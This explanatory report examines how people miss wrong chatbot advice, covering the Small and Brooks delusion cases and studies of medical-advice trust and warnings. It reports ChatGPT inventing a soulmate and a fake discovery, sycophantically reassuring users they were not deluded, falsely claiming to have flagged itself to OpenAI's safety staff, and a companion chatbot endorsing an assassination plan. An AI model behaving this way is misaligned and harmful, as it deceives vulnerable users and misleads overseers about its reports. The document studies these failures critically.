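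Someone who asks a chatbot for investment advice once and follows it cannot see how she would have done with a different answer, even if she watches her accounts closely. Choukhmane and colleagues found that messages from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 less wealth at age 60, on average, than messages from people who had. Women's messages led to about $60,000 less than men's. The model was partly responding to what people wrote, but it also recommended a lower proportion of shares when the researchers added "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to the same message. Some of that difference may be appropriate, since women live longer on average and may face different risks at work. The advice also varied by chance. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points.

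Other missed choices are smaller and just as hard to notice. When asked about tax refunds in the 2025 test by Which?, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees alongside the free government service. A person who picks one of the companies may be satisfied with her refund even though she paid a fee she could have avoided.

In an article carried by Live Science, the finance professor Pawan Jain imagines a woman called Suzy who asks a chatbot about retirement. The chatbot doesn't account for her husband being younger and in poor health, which can change the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. It also recommends converting her retirement savings to a different type of account. The conversion raises her taxable income, which increases her premiums two years later for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. By then, she may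 not connect the increase with the chatbot's advice.

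## Two people who believed a chatbot's inventions for weeks

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT invented a soulmate for Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, and arranged for them to meet. She saw several signs that ChatGPT was wrong but still believed it for almost two months. That same spring, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, that he had made a great mathematical discovery. By coincidence, both of them stopped believing it on May 24.

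### A soulmate who never arrived

Small had used ChatGPT to work on scripts for about a year and a half when she asked it how long they had been writing together. It answered correctly, then added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for "much longer", according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Small believes in past lives and wanted to know more.

Bond (2026) reports the rest of the story for the US broadcaster NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, using transcripts that Small shared. ChatGPT, running on the GPT-4o model, named itself Solara and said that Small had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives. Small thought the first messages were crazy, but she was soon spending ten or more hours a day talking to it. It told her she would meet her soulmate, a Los Angeles writer called Aven, just before sunset on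 April 27, at a bench overlooking the sea in a nature preserve near her home.

| When | What Small found | How ChatGPT explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 27 | No bench where ChatGPT had described one | It had the place slightly wrong; the meeting would be at a city beach a mile away |
| April 27, around sunset | Nobody by the lifeguard stand | She should be patient. "She's real. She's coming." |
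| April 27, later | Still nobody. In its ordinary voice, ChatGPT apologised and said the promised meeting was not true | In Solara's voice again, it said the soulmate wasn't ready and Small had been brave to go |
| May 24, 3:14 p.m. | Nobody at a bookstore in Los Angeles | The soulmate was still coming. When Small confronted it, ChatGPT admitted misleading her twice |

The missing bench was good evidence that ChatGPT had invented the meeting, since a person who planned to wait on a bench would presumably know whether it existed. But ChatGPT moved the meeting a mile, to a real beach that Small loved, and that was enough to keep her believing. An empty beach is also weaker evidence than a refusal at an airline desk, because real people run late or lose their nerve. ChatGPT's apology in the car was the strongest evidence she got before May 24, but it took the apology back almost at once.

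ChatGPT had made Aven up. The story made Small happy for much of April and May, and most of the harm came when she learned that it was false. By the second meeting she had more to lose, because ChatGPT had also told her that her soulmate would help her break into Hollywood. She cried hard at the bookstore and later saw a therapist to work through what had happened.

### A discovery that began with pi

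Milton (2026) follows Brooks's story day by day in *Man vs. Machine*. It began on May 6, after Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. He asked ChatGPT about pi and remarked that mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. They had exchanged only 36 messages when he wondered whether numbers might change over time and ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil".

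ChatGPT named the idea "chronoarithmics", said it was worth patenting, and then claimed the idea could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On May 15, at ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others.

ChatGPT answered each of his doubts, as it had answered Small's. When he said he had not finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. When officials did not reply, it told him a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking out for a black van. His brother thought he was manic, but ChatGPT said his brother had not seen how methodically he had worked.

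The encryption claim was easy to test, because anyone who can break encryption can read a stranger's encrypted message. One cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to crack, then stopped responding. But Brooks had no training in programming and did not understand the code ChatGPT had him run, so he relied on ChatGPT to tell him whether it had worked.

The first time he consulted Google's Gemini, it answered that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. This encouraged him, although it left open whether the theory was right. On May 24, after dozens of researchers had ignored his news of a message from aliens, he opened a new chat and asked a more neutral, hypothetical question about the odds that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until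 he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, leaves out the Einstein reply. The reply shows that a second chatbot is not automatically a good check. The fresh start and neutral wording probably helped Brooks at least as much as the change of chatbot.

ChatGPT fabricated the discovery and its test results. When Brooks, who was barely eating and sleeping badly, asked whether he was delusional, it falsely reassured him that he was not. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and went into therapy. He called the episode "the most traumatic thing in my life". His work had suffered too, and his youngest son had told him in tears, "I hate pi". His lawyers say he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21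 days. This averages more than 14 hours a day, so it may include time spent waiting for programs to run.

### A report to OpenAI that did not exist

After ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false, Brooks asked it to report itself to OpenAI. It said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it said it had submitted several critical flags and that OpenAI's staff would review the session.

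Brooks told his story to The New York Times that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read it and then studied the full conversation of more than a million words. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that Adler found ChatGPT's promises so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had gained the ability to keep them. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

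This fabrication could itself have done harm, because someone who thinks a safety team is already reading the chat may not contact anyone else. Brooks did email OpenAI. Adler found that the company's replies were mostly generic and included advice on personalisation settings, though one support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Adler also ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label messages, on one of Brooks's conversations. Of more than 200 replies from ChatGPT, they flagged 83 percent for over-validating him and 86 percent for unwavering agreement. Adler concludes that OpenAI had the means to notice the problem and did not use them. The figures only partly support the claim that OpenAI had the means, because they come from a single conversation. Without knowing how often the classifiers flag ordinary chats, it is also hard to say whether they would have singled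 out Brooks among hundreds of millions of users.

### Why asking "is this real?" is a weak check

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to his lawyers, and each time it reassured him. When Small asked whether Aven was real, ChatGPT replied that Aven "wakes up in the morning and brushes her teeth like anyone else". Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man with a background in coding, spent six months trying to build a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT's help. His chatbot failed whenever he tested it, but when he asked ChatGPT if the project was real, it answered "Oh yeah, absolutely", he told CBS News.

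ChatGPT could not look at the beach or check whether Aven had left home. It produced its answer largely from the conversation so far, which by then contained many messages written as if Aven were real, and the reply that best fits such a conversation is also written as if she were real.

A check is useful only if it would probably give a different answer when the claim is false. Suppose a chatbot that has been telling such a story would say "yes, it's real" 95 times in 100 if the story were true, and 90 times in 100 if it were false. A yes then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 95/90, or about 1.06, so odds of 1 to 1,000 hardly change. Asking 50 times adds little, because each answer draws on the same conversation and its earlier reassurances. A no would be stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely if the story is false. On these invented figures, Small had more reason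 to believe the apology on April 27 than any of the promises before it.

But ChatGPT's admissions are not reliable either. Brooks was already accusing it of misleading him when it said that it had, and agreeing with an angry user can also be sycophancy. It then made the false promises about OpenAI's safety team in the same exchanges.

Sycophancy partly explains both cases, but it can involve more than agreeing with a user's latest message. When Small doubted that Aven existed, ChatGPT defended the story she had spent many weeks hoping was true. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, which gave it more of her history to work with. OpenAI had already withdrawn its overly agreeable GPT-4o update when Brooks first asked about pi, so the withdrawal did not solve the problem. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, a post by a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability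 testing, argues that the company had not run the right tests to catch the sycophancy.

Long conversations seem to make things worse. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users. Messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, and messages declaring romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may prompt more of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in long chats. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that reading one reply at a time can miss the danger, because each may look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone losing touch with reality.

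These people stopped believing because of something outside the conversation. Small went to a bookstore and found it empty. Brooks got no reply from the researchers and started a fresh chat with Gemini. Nicholls saw a television report about Brooks. James, a New York man who had spent $900 on computer equipment to free a ChatGPT he believed was alive, recognised himself in the New York Times article.

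### Hallucinating with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks the usual talk of AI hallucinations misses how much the user takes part. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) distinguishes a chatbot hallucinating "at" people, by giving them false answers, from people hallucinating "with" it. Her argument rests on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and their tools. In the theory's best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps addresses in a notebook that serves as his memory. Osler imagines Otto using a chatbot instead. If it adds a museum that doesn't exist to his list of favourite places, and perhaps a generated photo of him there, he may come to remember a visit that never happened.

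False beliefs can also start with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom clinicians later judged psychotic, told a companion chatbot called Sarai that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai called the plan "very wise", and on Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. People use other people's agreement to judge what is real, and Osler argues that a chatbot can supply that agreement while also serving as a tool for thinking.

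Small and Brooks each contributed to their own false beliefs. Brooks had a vague thought about numbers, and ChatGPT turned it into a named theory with test results. Small believed in past lives, and ChatGPT added Aven, a date and a beach.

Osler's account fits the way Brooks's belief collapsed once he saw a persuasive case against it. In clinical use, a delusion is a false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it, whereas his gave way after about half an hour of argument between two chatbots. But his belief can also be explained more simply, without a theory of shared thinking. ChatGPT gave him false evidence and he believed it, much as people believe a con artist.

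Osler accepts that some readers will reject the theory, but her practical point, that chatbots usually take the user's account of their own life as given, does not depend on it. She writes that when someone asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer, without asking whether the inheritance exists. Better fact-checking would not fully solve this, because nobody publishes the facts of most family disputes. It could have helped Brooks more, because his claims about encryption were testable.

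### What 185 reports describe

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of cases in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Between August 2025 and February 2026, people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them filled in a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped found. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 185 of 237 reports. Pairs of raters with clinical experience then recorded what each report described.

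| Described in the report | Users themselves (95) | Relatives, partners and others (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional beliefs | 48% | 62% | 55% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% | 32% |
| Chatbot challenged beliefs | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% | 57% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% | 21% |
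| Job loss | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| Financial loss | 6% | 12% | 9% |

Four of the reports by relatives and others described a suicide. Among the users who wrote about themselves, 28 said the chatbot had claimed to be conscious. Only eight reports mentioned recovery.

Relatives reported isolation far more often than users did. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise their own symptoms, or that relatives may write in about more severe cases. The relatives' form also asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others.

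The low figure for challenged beliefs may understate how often chatbots push back. Someone whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion would have little reason to fill in a form about harm, and a report may not mention a challenge that did happen. Deciding what counted as a delusion was also difficult. The paired raters agreed on 71 percent of reports, and a third rater settled the rest.

Morrin and colleagues state that their study cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The participants chose to report harm, nobody verified their accounts or diagnoses, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without trouble. Danish psychiatric records are a better source for estimating frequency because they do not depend on volunteers. The timing of the cases is only suggestive. Most of the 86 cases with a known start date began between April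 and September 2025, soon after ChatGPT gained its longer memory, but ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the support group had only started that spring.

### Prior beliefs and vulnerability

Some of these people might have become ill or been badly disappointed without a chatbot. Of the 185 reports, 32 percent mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this figure is too low because the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses. Among users who wrote about themselves, 55 percent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 8 percent had previously been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may also start using a chatbot heavily because of the illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated" psychosis because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

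Small's belief in past lives made the story easier to accept, and she says she wanted a happy ending. But that belief would not have sent her to a particular lifeguard stand at sunset on April 27. ChatGPT promised her a soulmate and supplied the place and time, and Small insists that she never asked it for role play.

Brooks says he had no history of mental illness. His marriage had ended in 2022, he had used ChatGPT to work through his feelings, and he had long felt capable of more. He sent early screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic. By the end he was sleeping badly and smoking a lot of cannabis, both of which can feed paranoia. The poor sleep and cannabis may explain why he got worse, but not why he first believed in the discovery. Much of this history comes from Brooks and his lawyers, and his suit, like Rosenthal's, gives only one side.

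The most plausible explanation for both cases is that ChatGPT supplied the false claims and kept defending them, and that Small and Brooks found them persuasive because the claims matched their hopes. This could have happened without either of them being ill.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called the lawsuits over mental health crises, including Brooks's, "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions.

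OpenAI also says that GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. If 5 percent of replies were still sycophantic, a conversation as long as the one Adler tested would contain about ten such replies. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

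In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Small had used. Many users loved it for sounding emotional and human. Its retirement does not end the problem, because members of the support group have described similar experiences with other companies' chatbots. Of the 185 reports, 15 named Character.AI, 8 named Gemini and 7 named Claude.

Small still finds chatbots useful. When she feels a conversation drawing her in, she makes the chatbot return to what she calls "assistant mode".

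## Experiments on whether people notice wrong advice

Micky Small and Allan Brooks had weeks to discover that ChatGPT was wrong, but someone who asks about a headache usually reads one answer and decides what to do. Researchers have tested how well people judge such answers by deliberately showing them wrong ones, or by giving them a chatbot and a medical problem to solve. People caught many crude errors but often accepted plausible false reassurance, and general warnings did little to help.

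### Five wrong answers about common symptoms

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Five complaints each appeared in three exchanges, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer in one of the three. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the advice was accurate, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

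| Subject of the wrong answer | Judged it accurate | Neutral | Judged it inaccurate | Average willingness to follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% | 3.75 |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% | 2.87 |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 2.54 |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% | 2.44 |

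Participants did better with the ten correct answers, each of which between 62 and 87 percent of them judged accurate.

The wrong heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous", and few people believed such a sweeping claim. The wrong headache answer blamed "eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water. That is good advice for many headaches, which makes it hard to reject, but it could be disastrous for someone having a stroke. Only 41.7 percent rejected it, and the same share rejected the wrong answer about chest pain. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily when the danger is well known, as with chest pain, than when the complaint is a rash or heartburn, but their chest pain result is evidence against this.

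All participants saw the exchanges in the same order. In the researchers' numbering, the second of every three exchanges contains the wrong answer. If participants saw them in that order, they read a correct answer telling the user to call emergency services about chest pain just before the wrong one, a hint that real users don't get. The fixed order may also have made participants more suspicious as they went along, since the two errors they caught most often, about heartburn and fever, came last.

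Someone who believes an answer may still check it. 73.9 percent said they would seek a second opinion after the wrong headache answer, and 87.8 percent said so after the wrong chest-pain answer. But these are intentions in an imagined situation. In real life, many people in KFF's March poll never followed up with a professional.

Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write the exchanges and decided themselves which answers were wrong, without asking a clinician to check. They also did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so they cannot separate their effects. Trust did not clearly depend on age, gender, earlier chatbot use or how well people thought they understood health information, but a sample of 115 people could easily miss small differences.

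### Answers that doctors doubted

Errors written for an experiment may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots make themselves. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied errors that an AI model made itself. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the design and numbers in detail. The team took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and the team used these ratings to class 56 percent of the answers as high accuracy and 44 percent as low.

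In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, of which 30 were high-accuracy and 30 were low-accuracy.

| Participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
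| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

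The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds, because HealthTap's doctors write short, hurried replies. One reply, about taping fingers for football, contains several misspellings, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's. Comparing the two groups of AI answers is more useful because they read equally well. Participants were only eight percentage points more likely to judge an answer valid if it came from the more accurate group.

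The "low accuracy" label is also imprecise. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called maybe accurate counted as low-accuracy, although none called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some participants who accepted a "low-accuracy" answer may have accepted a decent one. The experiment is good evidence that people struggle to tell strong medical answers from doubtful ones, but weaker evidence that they accept dangerous ones.

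### When people do the asking

In both of these studies, people read a finished answer to someone else's question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) let participants question a chatbot themselves. The team gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

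The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used one language model, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
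|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group were better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so. This implies that they succeeded in somewhat under half of their responses. The four groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, which matters more for safety, and 43 percent of all responses were right. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbots therefore did not improve people's decisions, but the study does not show that they made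 those decisions worse.

### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they were given the whole scenario, but only 69 percent of the time in conversation. Participants named one in fewer than 35 percent of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points because the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, and by at least another 34 because participants left it out of their answers after a model had named it.

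The first loss came partly from people leaving out important information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only some of the important symptoms. In seven of those, the person mentioned more later. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", much as the Swiss patient had asked only whether visual disturbance was possible after his procedure.

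The second loss is better evidence of whether people can recognise a wrong answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were right. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were right. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34 percent of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

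The models also made mistakes that a user had little chance of noticing. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. A model correctly sent one to emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation, and resting in the dark is familiar advice for a migraine.

A few participants did better. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have deliberately withheld symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later.

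Acting out a scenario differs from being ill in ways that could push the results in either direction. Participants had a complete written list of symptoms, which real patients lack. But they earned £2.25 for taking part and risked nothing by getting the answer wrong, whereas a person with a terrible headache has good reason to read carefully and ask again.

### Whether newer chatbots would do better

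Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and members of the public. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, a paper from July 2026, still relies on the 2024 data for its main evidence about real users.

Several newer studies test models without people. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent triage failures come from how researchers set up the test. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines whether models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plan. These tests are useful because a model that asks good questions could prevent much of the first loss, but they do not show what a person would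 do with the answer.

A second AI cannot stand in for the person either. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose.

Newer chatbots may reduce both losses. OpenAI says its models have become better at asking for missing context, and a chatbot that gives one clear recommendation leaves the user less to sort out than one that lists several possible illnesses. So the 2024 percentages are probably too pessimistic for today's best models. But a clearer recommendation is also more persuasive when it is wrong, so people could get better advice overall while catching fewer of the remaining errors. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News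 that AI has the knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

### How length and fluency hide mistakes

Even people who are looking for errors can miss them in a well-written answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. Two others rated the same answers and then analysed the three raters' judgements. In one question, a traveller wanted help planning a spring trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom but could only go in mid-May. Mistral's chatbot LeChat suggested three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then. The raters seldom reported misplaced information of this kind, and often treated extra detail as an advantage.

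The raters also gave credit for length and for the number of references, sometimes without checking whether the references were good. When the researchers asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but Gemini's answer was not better in proportion to its length. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that do not exist, including a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, then listed other changes as though they answered the question. None of the three raters objected. This was a fairly mild failing, because Gemini had already given the essential fact.

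Three raters from one research group cannot show how common such oversights are. The study also did not compare long and short versions of the same answer, so it cannot measure the effect of length. Oliveira and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and others in which longer answers raised people's confidence even when they were less accurate. Still, the three raters were academics who knew the study's purpose, and an ordinary user planning a holiday is likely to read less critically.

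Answers that are easy to read may be worse. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three highly. Laypeople tended to have more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians found most accurate and complete. Because only ten laypeople took part, this is weak evidence at most.

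A confident tone seems to matter less than people might expect. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, participants rated how confident the answers sounded, out of 7. Correct answers averaged 5.4 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording, while wrong answers averaged 4.0 and 4.1. Participants apparently thought the answers they agreed with sounded more confident, whatever the wording. The wording may also have hardly differed, since the researchers did not check this and a single "probably" is easy to overlook.

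The fewest people rejected the wrong answers about headache and chest pain, which were both tentative. Hedging may make false reassurance harder to reject, because "it's probably just eye strain" is less clearly false than "heartburn is never dangerous". The survey cannot confirm this, because the tentative answers also dealt with different symptoms from the others.

### Checking when the stakes seem high

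Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about how they use ChatGPT and similar tools. Of those who used them, 38 percent said they always verify the answers, 51 percent do so selectively and 11 percent never do. A quarter described adjusting their checks to the possible consequences of a mistake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70 to 80 percent when an answer "has to be correct".

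This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it depends on people recognising when the stakes are high. Another respondent would never trust ChatGPT with important questions in an unfamiliar field, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. The Seattle man's question about table salt could easily have seemed like an everyday one.

Other respondents checked answers only when they suspected a problem. One did so "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", and another followed a gut instinct. That works for nonsense and crude claims, but fluent false reassurance and harmful omissions give readers no reason to suspect a problem.

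People probably check less than they say. Ryser and colleagues cite an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Some of their own respondents said they always check answers, then admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited largely through a university and LinkedIn, so their respondents may be more careful than most users. Of the respondents who used these tools, 82 percent knew about hallucinations, yet 49 percent said this had not changed their trust.

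A larger experiment suggests that higher stakes make people somewhat more cautious. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned UK adults to different conversations, including 20-minute discussions with GPT-4o about personal matters such as their health. Of those who had these discussions, 75 percent later said they had followed the advice. For severe problems with high-stakes recommendations, the share was 60 percent, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Much of the advice may have been good, so these figures do not measure how often people miss errors.

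People pay attention to the reasons a chatbot gives. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. When the researchers gave the advice poor justifications, few people adopted it, according to a summary in *Tailored to you* (2026). Attention to reasons offers some protection against badly justified advice, but much less against the wrong headache answer, because eye strain does cause headaches.

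### Why general warnings do little

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, is the best overview of whether general warnings like ChatGPT's label work. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Someone can doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, perhaps because checking takes too long. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of all the measures in the review.

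Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and others in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. A warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how often they took its advice. In an experiment by Spearing and others, people who learned in advance that AI is an unreliable source trusted it less in general, but specific false claims from an AI influenced them about as much as they would have without the warning.

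A general warning cannot help people tell good answers from bad ones, because the same warning appears under both. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and she would normally act on all of them. If the warning makes her ignore 20 at random, she avoids about two wrong answers but also loses about 18 good ones. Bo and others gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. A constant warning reduced over-reliance in some versions of the task, but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

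Denecke and Gabarron's results on disclaimers are harder to interpret. After a correct answer about a rash that included a disclaimer, 50.4 percent of participants said they would seek a second opinion, compared with 87.8 percent after the wrong chest-pain answer, which had no disclaimer. The symptom and the advice seem to have mattered more than the disclaimer. But only one of the five wrong answers included a disclaimer, and the wording of the disclaimers varied, so the survey was not a fair test of their effect.

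Shekar and colleagues randomly told some participants that the answers came from an AI and others that they came from a doctor. The label made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the low-accuracy answers.

### Cues that point to a particular error

Warnings work better when they are specific to the answer the user is reading. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors across three kinds of task when researchers told them where the AI tended to fail. For personal advice, users might be warned that the chatbot often gets recent tax rates wrong. The warning would need updating with each new version of the model, since each version fails in different places.

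Uncertain wording can also help if it reflects real uncertainty. In experiments by Steyvers and others, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, tone had almost no link to accuracy. Two of the seven tentative answers were wrong, as were three of the eight confident ones.

In a large experiment by Kim and others, explanations made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader an easy way to check it, as a link does.

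A link helps only those who open it and understand what they find. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page with the correct refund rule, and Moffatt still relied on the chatbot's answer. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) warns that a model can get the citation wrong in the same way as the answer, and that users may take the mere presence of a citation as proof. Oliveira's raters sometimes did this. Still, a good link may be one of the few ways to correct a harmful omission. A page about paracetamol doses is likely to mention cold remedies even if the chatbot did not.

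Some designs make people stop and think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca and others tested several of these on decisions about nutrition, including cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, and found that they can reduce over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues caution that such designs may reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. People who are busy or tired may notice a problem and carry on anyway. In an experiment by Liu and others, 77 people used a language model for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan, and the researchers planted plausible false information in its replies. Those who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs and sometimes hesitated over the false information before accepting it.

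Most of this research used quizzes, logic problems or other tasks with little at stake, and none of the studies in the review compared risky topics with safe ones. So it is unclear whether people examine a chatbot's medical answers more closely than its answers about, say, films.

Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the symptom, such as telling someone with chest pain that it could be a heart attack and that they should call an ambulance. Such warnings are much more useful than advice to consult a professional. But a chatbot can add one only if it has detected the danger, so the people who most need a warning, those whose chatbot missed the danger, won't get one.

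## How often wrong answers lead to harm

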